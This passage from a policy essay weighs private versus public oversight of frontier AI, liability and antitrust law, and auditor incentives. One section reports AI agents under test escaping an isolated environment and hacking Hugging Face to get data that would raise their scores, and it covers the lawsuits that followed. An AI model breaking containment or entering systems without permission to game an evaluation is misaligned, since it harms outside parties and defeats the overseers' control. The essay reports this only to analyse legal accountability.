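However, good procedures do not guarantee good results. Hussain and Moriarty cite critics of the council who found that it had failed to meet its goal of reducing deforestation. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in factories that supply large brands, where years of private audits brought no significant improvement in overtime, safety or even child labour. They also deny having claimed that voluntary rules are better than law. Eberlein's *Who Fills the Global Governance Gap?* criticises their theory for treating companies as substitutes that do what governments leave undone.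 This criticism is fair for AI, since government testers, state laws and the European Union's rules already fill part of the gap.

### Why companies should not have a vote

Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty's *Accountable to Whom?* (2018) accepts that companies have gained political power and should be held accountable for it, but argues that Scherer and Palazzo's model gets this accountability backwards. The paper distinguishes a "functionary", which carries out a policy and answers for the result, from a "supervising authority", which helps to decide the policy and holds functionaries to account. The model was supposed to bring companies under democratic control, but it makes them supervising authorities.

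Hussain and Moriarty would object to companies helping to make policy even if three balanced chambers kept them from dominating. They argue that competition constantly pushes a company to argue for whatever raises its profits, so it would have the wrong motives for governing even with only one vote in a hundred. They also argue that a company cannot claim to represent its staff and shareholders politically, because people join it mainly for economic reasons, much as people join a basketball team mainly to play basketball. They would therefore leave policy to political campaigning groups and other "politically representative organisations" and give companies no part in making it.

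AI developers could object that many of their employees care about safety and joined for that reason. Hussain and Moriarty allow that people may work for a company partly because they share its values. But these employees still work for a firm that has to raise money and keep up with its rivals, and a rule that delays a release by six months threatens both.

The more serious difficulty is that a body without developers may not know enough to write a good test. It can get most of that knowledge by calling developers as witnesses, as a court hears from engineers after a bridge collapses without putting them on the jury. Hussain and Moriarty also admit that campaigning groups leave some legitimate interests unrepresented. A public body would have to choose the groups carefully, and a private AI body has the further problem that its founders would choose them.

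### Questions for a private AI body

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy that bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) could meet without being democratic in the way that a state is. They argue that a legitimate institution has the right to rule, which is more than being widely believed to have it. Its officials are justified in making rules and trying to get people to comply, and those people have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that does not depend on whether they like each rule.

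They think requiring institutions to be fully just would be self-defeating, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions to make progress towards it. They therefore propose a more modest standard with several parts, most of which can be turned into questions for a private AI body.

| Standard | Question for the body | A bad sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid persistent violations of basic human rights? | It learns of a danger to people's lives and lets its members keep it secret |
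| Comparative benefit | Does it protect people better than any realistic alternative would? | A public agency could do more, and the founders oppose one |
| Integrity | Does it follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals? | It relaxes a deadline for its largest funder |
| Consent of democratic states | Do democracies that respect rights continue to accept it? | Only one government has seen its rules |
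| Usable information | Can those who are meant to check it understand what it does? | It publishes scores without describing the tests |
| Openness to revision | Can outsiders challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to? | Only members may propose changes |
| Independent critics | Can anyone with different interests check what it says? | Every expert critic depends on a member for grants or access |

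Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the first three standards it meets, and the better it meets them. One that falls short might still be legitimate for a while if the alternatives are grim and it is willing to improve. A flawed AI body could claim some leniency for this reason while no public body does the same work.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these standards, so Buchanan and Keohane advise them to look at how it responds to requests for information. Refusal is grounds for suspicion, as it is when the seller of a used car will not let a mechanic examine it. An AI oversight body would have good reason to keep some things secret, such as tests that would help an attacker, but it could show those to a few independent experts and publish everything else.

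An institution can also too easily claim to be accountable. The World Bank, they note, was highly accountable to its largest donor countries, but this did little for the people its decisions affected. An AI body that reports faithfully to the developers who fund it would have the same defect.

They wrote about institutions that states create, so a developer might say that their standard is too strict for a private association. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the requirements for legitimacy depend partly on which communities must accept an institution's authority and partly on wider social norms. A private association may therefore face different standards, but not necessarily easier ones. Engineers may be satisfied with a body that designs good tests, while a hospital that could lose its computers to an attack will want to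 know who decided that the model was safe enough.

### What developers can say in reply

**Members may not join freely.** A company that signs a contract to follow a body's rules has a reason to follow even the ones it dislikes, but it may not have had much choice about signing. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak country can hardly stay out of the WTO, because it would lose too much trade. Similarly, if customers and insurers began to demand an AI body's certificate that costs $2 million per model, a start-up with 30 employees would have to pay or lose its customers.

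Some developers could not join however much they spent. If the standard requires a company to be able to withdraw a model after release, a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot comply, because anyone may have kept a copy. The danger of open-weight models might justify the requirement, but the companies that wrote it sell access to closed models and would gain from it.

Developers cannot consent on the public's behalf. If two neighbours agree to hold a shooting match across a road, their agreement does not entitle them to endanger passers-by.

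Industry bodies can give harmless advice that people are free to ignore, but a rating that unlocks government contracts or cheaper insurance is a way of ruling by Buchanan and Keohane's definition, even if the body calls it a recommendation. They count an institution as ruling if it tries to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. The people who write such a rating should expect to answer for it as rule-makers.

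The body can also err by advising that a model is safe enough for general release when it isn't. A developer may then release the model, and a government may become less vigilant. Someone in Brazil who later loses money to a fraud that the model made easier never received the advice, so they had no chance to reject it.

The best reply to Cordelli, who allows provisional private action, is that the arrangement is temporary. This reply needs some evidence, because founders can describe a permanent body as temporary. Founders could provide it by setting a date when the body's powers expire, publishing the terms for handing its tests and records to a public agency, and supporting a law to create that agency.

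Even founders who sincerely intend to hand their work over to the state may find it hard to do so. Cordelli observes that specialists tend to move from government to better-paid private jobs, and that a government that relies on private organisations gradually loses the knowledge it needs to supervise them. A testing body that spends two years hiring the government's best testers could leave the state less able to take over than before. If demand for a law also fades, the founders will have helped cause the lack of regulation that they say they are making up for.

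### When the state may not deserve trust

Some developers say they want rules but fear the regulator. In September 2026, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, takes this as a warning in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Gadinis explains that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet agency for AI, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a release, and the Treasury wants a body modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In each case, Gadinis says, the president could fire the official in charge at will.

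A president could delay a critic's model and approve a friend's without proper review. An official who complied would be carrying out a private will in Cordelli's sense, despite working for the government, so a regulator can belong to the government and still not act for the public.

Gadinis would instead have an independent board write a standard for developers and have auditors check whether they meet it. He takes the idea from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and it operated as a club for about a quarter of a century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the committee cut its board's ties to the industry that funded the board. Board members began working full time, gave up their positions at firms, and drew salaries from a foundation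 they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it.

The accountants' board is a good model, but it offers little support for developers that want to run an AI board themselves. It became independent by separating from the industry after the SEC insisted on it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards, so the standards still get their force from governments. If every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, the SEC does too, and Gadinis's design needs someone else to insist that an AI board be independent of the industry. States, foreign governments and large customers are the obvious candidates.

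The argument from distrust also does not justify developers keeping the state out altogether. Presidents have long been able to dismiss the heads of the US drug and environmental regulators, yet few people conclude that drug companies should approve their own drugs. American voters can remove a president but not the board of a private AI body. People in other countries can remove neither, and may see little reason to trust three Californian companies more than the White House. A veto shared among several governments would serve them better than control by either.

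### Which jobs a private body may do

None of these papers was written to divide up the four jobs of AI oversight, but their arguments support different answers for each. The table splits the last job in two because expelling a member that has agreed to the rules is very different from punishing a company that never joined.

| Job | Cordelli | Ferretti | Scherer and Palazzo | Hussain and Moriarty | Buchanan and Keohane |
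| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting standards | Provisionally, while working for a public body | As a second best, while pressing for law | Yes, if the people affected can take part | Yes, if representative groups decide and companies have no vote | Yes, if democracies accept it and outsiders can challenge it |
| Testing | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, as a stopgap or under a law | Yes | Yes, if the testers answer to representative groups | Yes, if outsiders can check the work |
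| Publishing results | Yes | Yes, especially to lawmakers | Yes, as part of public debate | Yes | Yes, and it should |
| Acting on members' breaches | Provisionally, under a contract | As a second best | Yes, under rules made by open debate | Yes, if companies do not decide the penalty | Yes, if it treats members alike |
| Punishing outsiders | No | No, this needs law | Only under rules the outsiders had a real part in making | Not if companies decide | Better left to legislatures |

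Testing is the easiest job to defend, because it gives people information without taking any decision away from them. If a private tester is biased, another can repeat the work, provided the developer gives it the same access. Anyone may also test a model that is free to download, just as a consumer magazine may test a car without asking the manufacturer.

Publishing is nearly as easy to defend, though the conflict of interest is greater. A body funded by three large developers has an obvious motive to publish bad results about a small competitor sooner than bad results about its funders. It could reduce suspicion of bias by setting the same publication timetable for every developer before it runs any tests.

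Setting standards is harder because it requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and tests can only measure the risk. A private body may set a provisional limit for its own members, but it should state that the limit is a value judgment and let people outside the industry contest it. The public should not have to accept more danger because a stricter limit would delay a member's launch.

A body may also fine or expel a member under rules that the member accepted, as a sports league does, though this will be difficult if the member pays a third of its budget. Outsiders have not accepted those rules, so the body has less right to punish them. One cloud provider may turn away a customer it considers reckless, since the customer can go elsewhere. If all the large providers agree to refuse anyone without the body's certificate, they have created a licence to develop AI without a legislature's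 vote. Buchanan and Keohane would have independent groups do the monitoring and leave sanctions to legislatures. A private body that finds a dangerous model at a company outside its membership may warn the public and give its evidence to a government, even one that has been slow to act.

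## What the law demands of companies and what it forbids

AI developers have some legal duties even if Congress does not act. Courts can hold a company liable for harm when no regulator has written a rule about its product, just as people could sue a careless carriage driver long before anyone needed a licence to drive. General law also limits what rivals may agree among themselves, and it can make a private overseer pay damages for a careless decision.

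### Human rights without a statute

In 2011 the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, drafted by the political scientist John Ruggie. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. According to the official commentary, that responsibility goes beyond obeying national law and exists whether or not the state is able or willing to do its part. Under the principles, then, the lack of a federal AI law in the United States does not excuse a developer from respecting human rights.

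The principles also describe human rights due diligence, in which a company assesses how its activities might affect people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether its response worked, and tells outsiders how it is dealing with the problem. A developer whose model might be able to break into hospital computers would test for that ability before release, fix the problem or hold the model back, and publish enough for hospitals to judge whether it had dealt with the risk.

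The principles come close to requiring companies to create outside oversight, but they do not require it. A company may use its own experts to assess the risks, and the commentary describes independent verification of its reports only as something that can make them more credible. Companies need not promote rights beyond their own activities and business relationships, so Google does not breach the principles by leaving Meta's models untested. The principles are also not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company simply for breaking them. However, good works cannot offset a failure to respect rights, so a developer that pays for a testing institute is still responsible for a model it releases carelessly.

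### Shell's duty of care

Dutch judges have used the Guiding Principles to interpret a duty that does bind companies. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell for contributing to dangerous climate change. No statute specified how far Shell had to cut its emissions, but in 2021 the Hague District Court ordered it to reduce them by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. The court required only a serious effort on emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, which made up most of the total. It based the order on the unwritten standard of care in Dutch civil law, which is roughly how a reasonable company would behave.

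The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the emissions order against Shell in November 2024. The judges agreed that Shell has its own duty to limit emissions, and that a company can breach this duty while obeying every climate rule in force. But they could not derive a percentage cut for Shell from scientists' figures for the whole world and for the oil and gas sectors, because those figures did not show what one company with its own mix of fuels had to do. The judges also thought that limiting Shell's sales would achieve little, because other traders would sell the fuel instead. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

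American courts do not have to follow any of this. If a judge did recognise a similar duty for AI developers, it might be easier to enforce than Shell's, because a court could order a developer to let outsiders test a model for hacking ability before release without setting a percentage. The argument about other sellers would also be weaker, since testing a model makes it safer whatever competitors release. The claimant would still have to show that reasonable care requires testing by outsiders, and not just by a competent internal team.

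### Negligence and the tugboat radios

American courts mostly deal with careless companies through negligence law. The best-known case on lax industry standards concerns two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. The owners could say that most tug companies did not supply radios either.

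Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in 1932. Common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio was cheap compared with a barge full of coal. In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he put the comparison as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

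B < P × L

The formula works best if P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose an outside test costs a developer $3 million, including the delay, and would reduce the chance of a $2 billion attack on a power grid from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The test prevents an expected loss of $8 million, so skipping it is careless. If it would reduce the chance only to 0.9 percent, it prevents an expected loss of $2 million, and skipping it is reasonable. (These figures are invented, and a real court would have to guess at them.)

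A developer therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its rivals skip outside testing too. But a hospital that sued it would have to prove that an outside test would have prevented the attack, by showing that outsiders would have found the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it. Prevention was fairly easy to prove in the tugboat case, because other tugs had heard the forecasts and taken shelter. The developer could also reply that its own staff tested competently for the danger, though that reply is much weaker if executives overruled the staff.

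A US judge may treat a voluntary AI standard as evidence of reasonable care but does not have to, so Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Catastrophic Liability* when they infer from the tugboat case that such standards already have legal force. The Joint Commitment could still matter in court even though it is not binding. Once six companies have hired external auditors, a seventh that is sued after an accident will have to explain why it did not. But a developer that meets a weak industry standard may still be careless.

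### What directors must watch

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee the company. The main precedents come from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a judge held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for informing them whether the company is obeying the law. Later judgments limited liability to directors who set up no such system or knowingly ignored its warnings, and for years shareholders almost always lost these suits.

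*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company can win, at least when judges decide whether the case may go ahead. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that following them did not show that the directors had monitored a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

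Dangerous capabilities are surely as central a risk for an AI developer as listeria is for an ice cream maker. A board that never sees the results of its company's safety tests takes a legal risk, and the board committee that the Joint Commitment calls for would reduce that risk. *Marchand* does not require outside testers. They would be useful to directors mainly if they could report directly to the board, not through the executives who want to release the model.

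The lack of AI regulation makes shareholder suits against directors harder to win, because the directors' duty is mostly about obeying the law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The shareholders had not shown that the company broke a law, and poor management of a business risk was not enough. AI companies must still follow other laws, and their directors can be sued over those. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a shareholder of the software company Adobe sued 14 current and former directors and officers in April after several people had accused the company of infringing their copyrights. But any damages in such suits go to the company, so the suits do little for people outside it who were harmed by its model.

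### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of AI agents running on test versions of its models. The agents escaped from an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face to get data that would improve their scores. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that this made sense for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry.

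Instead, a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) and *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describe LASST as suing on its own behalf, though Duball calls the case a class action. LASST seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission. It says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

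In its suit against OpenAI, LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" enters a computer without permission or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes another state law, in force since January 2026, under which a company that developed or used an AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This blocks part of a defense OpenAI might raise, that the agents acted on their own. But LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It argues that employees or officers either knew what would happen or deliberately avoided finding out, and it points to OpenAI's decision to run the tests without the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

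California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers a community. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face, and that the company has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising safeguards and then breaking its own policies.

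*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to change OpenAI's testing, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Counting every user who saw a misleading promise would produce a far larger sum. The order to change the testing could matter more than the fines under either count, because a judge would then be supervising a developer's safety work without any new law.

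OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The tugboat owners made a similar point about radios. OpenAI's complaint is fair as an objection to whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't show that the company was careful.

Bonta's use of OpenAI's promises gives voluntary commitments some force, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to conclude that developers should promise less, since a developer that promises nothing about its testing can't mislead anyone about it. A legal duty to publish safety policies, such as California's, reduces the temptation to say less.

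### Proposals to widen liability

Slabe thinks civil suits are not enough, because damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong. American law usually makes a company criminally responsible for what its employees do on the job for its benefit. An AI agent is not an employee and has no guilty mind, so what the agents did to Hugging Face falls outside that rule. Slabe would create a new offence, modelled on a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, with internal use counting as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions.

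This would give developers a strong reason to let outsiders test their systems, since an independent test is better evidence of care than the company's own word. Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". That seems optimistic, because the precaution a lab missed tends to look obvious after a disaster. He considers but rejects a criminal offence that would convict even careful companies. For civil suits, he has some sympathy with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to make developers pay for harm however careful they were, as owners of wild animals must.

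None of these rules helps much if a company can't pay. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can afford, the other frontier developers should cover the rest in proportion to the risk each poses. The idea comes from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Suppose an accident costs $500 billion and the developer at fault can pay $200 billion. A rival that accounts for a quarter of the other developers' combined risk would owe $75 billion of the remaining $300 billion. Anthropic would then have a strong financial reason to pay for testing Meta's models, though it otherwise has little duty to do so.

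Friedman suggests estimating risk from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. These inputs measure a company's size better than its carelessness, and dividing the cost of testing by revenue has the same weakness. The large companies would also have a reason to keep risky newcomers out of the market. Friedman's plan and Slabe's both need a legislature to adopt them, so neither can work if the legislature refuses to act.

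### What a private overseer risks

A body that tests models or writes standards can become liable itself. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, covers what lawyers call negligent undertaking. It applies to anyone who provides a service to another, for pay or free of charge, and should recognise that the safety of third parties depends on it. If the provider is careless and someone suffers physical harm as a result, the provider may have to pay in any of three situations:

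- The carelessness increased the risk.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim.
- The harm happened because the other party or the victim relied on the service.

A testing institute could easily meet the last condition. If it wrongly reports that a model cannot help anyone attack a water supply, and the developer releases the model because of that report, people who fall ill in an attack the model aided could sue the institute. Someone who only lost money could not sue under this section. Developers can face the same kind of claim. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes negligent undertaking among its seven claims.

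In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a private standard-setter lost a negligence case. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. No test for the virus was available yet, but blood banks could have tested donors for traces of hepatitis B, which many people at high risk of AIDS also carried. The association, which wrote the industry's standards and inspected blood banks, had decided not to recommend that testing. A jury found it 30 percent responsible for the harm, and its share of the damages came to $405,000.

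The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The association argued that it owed Snyder nothing because it had never dealt with him or handled his blood. The judges looked at its power. Blood banks across the country followed its standards, state officials relied on them, and the association encouraged hospitals and patients to do the same. It knew that blood might transmit a fatal disease, and it could have recommended a precaution. The judges also refused to give it a government agency's immunity, because it was a private association that served its members' interests.

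Other courts may not agree. In *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), a California appeals court decided that the same association owed no duty to a child who had also contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The court gave weight to the scientific disagreement at the time and to the danger that liability would discourage groups from writing standards. That ruling is more relevant than the New Jersey ruling to an AI body in San Francisco.

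Even so, the reasoning in *Snyder* closely fits a body that sets standards for frontier AI. Such a body would have to decide on precautions before the science was settled, its members would bear the cost of any strict rule, and more people would rely on it as it became more successful. It could lower its legal risk by recording why it rejected a precaution, revising its standards when new evidence appears, stating what each test did not cover, and buying insurance. A contract can limit a developer's claims against the body, but it cannot remove the rights of people who did not sign it.

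### Standards as a weapon against competitors

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is the main limit on what developers may do together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As an article in Lawfare explains, courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts usually apply this more lenient rule to safety standards, but the Supreme Court has decided two cases in which companies abused such standards.

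*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel had begun selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had taken a customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then wrote the society's answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers.

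The society argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway because the two men had used the authority it had given them. The justices reasoned that the society was best placed to prevent such abuse and would take more care if it had to pay. If a developer's employee sat on an AI body's testing committee and advised customers that a competitor's model failed the standard, the body could likewise be liable, even if its director knew nothing about it.

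*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire safety association whose electrical code many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and asked the association to approve it. Makers of steel tubing recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they had been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the companies had packed the meeting of a private association, even though governments often adopted its code. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgment of the merits and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing them.

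Developers of closed models could repeat the steel companies' mistake by voting for a rule that no open-weight model can meet. They would be in a better legal position if independent experts wrote the rule, published the evidence for it and let the affected companies appeal. A 2004 federal law limits the antitrust damages a standards organisation must pay if it registers and follows fair procedures, but the law does not protect the companies that take part.

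### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement to delay releases carries much more antitrust risk than a common test. A test can increase competition by helping buyers compare products, but an agreed delay keeps products off the market for a while. Companies would struggle to defend the delay on safety grounds because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and companies could not agree to overrule that decision.

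*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case that four AI subscribers brought on 18 September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly supported him the same day. The subscribers, who hope to represent paying customers nationwide, claim that the essay and the public support for it amounted to an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

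The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Executives who praise an essay have not necessarily promised one another anything, and the Supreme Court decided in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to start an antitrust case. A signed schedule of delays would be much stronger evidence. Losing the case would also be expensive for the companies, since plaintiffs who win damages under the Sherman Act receive three times their loss.

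Amodei had asked the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to limit AI development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A company can consistently ask for both rules and an exemption, since it may want a temporary agreement until a law passes. But an exemption would last longer than any good intentions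 the companies may have.

Official guidance would be a smaller step. The FTC and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones, and they later extended the deadline for public comment to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, proposed that the new guidelines include a safe harbour for AI safety and security, which would describe joint work that the agencies would not challenge.

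Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects the views of a group of unnamed experts. Nearly all opposed having Congress create a special antitrust exemption. Several wanted the agencies to answer questions about particular plans. The Justice Department can already do this with a "business review letter," which tells a company whether the department intends to sue. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competitors. Another thought the developers' own conduct was the best argument for regulating them in advance.

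Another Just Security article points out that these letters often take months. That is a serious problem for companies that need to share news of a dangerous flaw within days, but much less of one for a standards body that will take a year to set up. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Antitrust law therefore gives developers good reason to be careful about coordinated delays, but little reason to withhold support for independent tests.

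AI developers may jointly ask Congress for a law that delays everyone's releases. Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even when the resulting law would benefit the companies that lobbied for it. A legislature can therefore legally impose a rule that rivals may not agree to among themselves.

### Giving public power to a private body

However, a legislature cannot simply pass its authority to the industry. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on working hours that would bind every other mine. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that it gave some companies power over their competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose coal prices to a public commission, which could approve, reject or change them, and the Court accepted this in 1940. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a similar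 arrangement, in which a private company helped calculate the charges that pay for telephone and internet subsidies but a federal agency made the final decision.

Congress could probably ask an AI standards body to draft tests that the Commerce Department could rewrite, much as the brokerage industry's regulator works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a law requiring every developer to follow rules set by three of them would be legally risky.

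If California set up an AI licensing board run by developers, calling it a state agency would not be enough to make it immune from antitrust law. State officials would also have to actively supervise it. The Supreme Court set that requirement in 2015, after North Carolina's dental board, which was run by practising dentists, ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth.

These limits apply when a government delegates its power to a private body. A private body that binds only members who signed its contract does not need that power, but it must still obey antitrust law. The table applies the American rules to four things a developer might do.

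| Action | Legal duty to do it | Main legal risk | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund outside testers | None in general, though reasonable care may require the tests | Misleading the public about how independent the testers are | Publish who pays and on what terms |
| Host testers inside the company | None in general; stronger if staff cannot judge a serious risk alone | A warning the company ignores becomes evidence that it knew | Send serious findings to the board and record what it did |
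| Design a standards body | None | Liability for careless standards, or for rules that shut out competitors | Independent experts, published reasons, appeals and insurance |
| Agree with rivals to delay releases | None, but a developer may have to hold back its own dangerous model | An antitrust suit for triple damages | Decide alone, ask for a business review letter, or lobby for a law |

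## Paying for independent evaluation

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Each company will presumably pay its own auditor, as companies pay the accountants who check their books. Payment can distort an auditor's judgment even when everyone involved is honest, so the risk goes beyond the usual worry that an auditor will take money to lie.

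### What a bad report costs the auditor

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year. The contract has four years left, but the developer can cancel it at any time. The auditor is about to write a bad report, which would raise the chance of immediate dismissal by 40 percentage points. On average, the report costs the auditor $3.2 million in fees:

0.40 × 4 years × $2 million = $3.2 million

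The loss of profit would be smaller, since a dismissed auditor no longer has to do the work and may find other clients. Even so, the auditor earns more if it finds nothing wrong.

This can affect the result without anyone lying, because AI tests leave much to interpretation. If a model completes 12 of the 20 steps in a simulated attack, an auditor could describe it as incapable of the attack or as nearly capable. Another week of testing might show which description is right, but the auditor can sincerely decide that the week isn't worth the cost. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

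Developers can also get lenient reports by choosing lenient auditors. Suppose five auditors all report honestly, but two are less easily worried than the others. If developers prefer those two, the other three lose business, and after a few years most reports are reassuring even though no auditor has changed its judgment.

Now suppose that an outside body picks the auditor and pays it the same $2 million a year, and that the developer cannot dismiss it. A bad report then does not raise the auditor's chance of dismissal, so the auditor loses no fees by writing one. The auditor might still hope to sell the developer consulting or get its staff hired there, so the outside body would need separate rules against both.

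Another approach is to let the developer keep choosing its auditor and to penalize auditors who overlook problems. If outsiders discover only 5 percent of the overlooked problems, the penalty has to exceed $64 million to outweigh the $3.2 million. If someone repeats a fifth of the audits and always catches what the auditor overlooked, a penalty of just over $16 million is enough. Many small auditors could not pay either amount.

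### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

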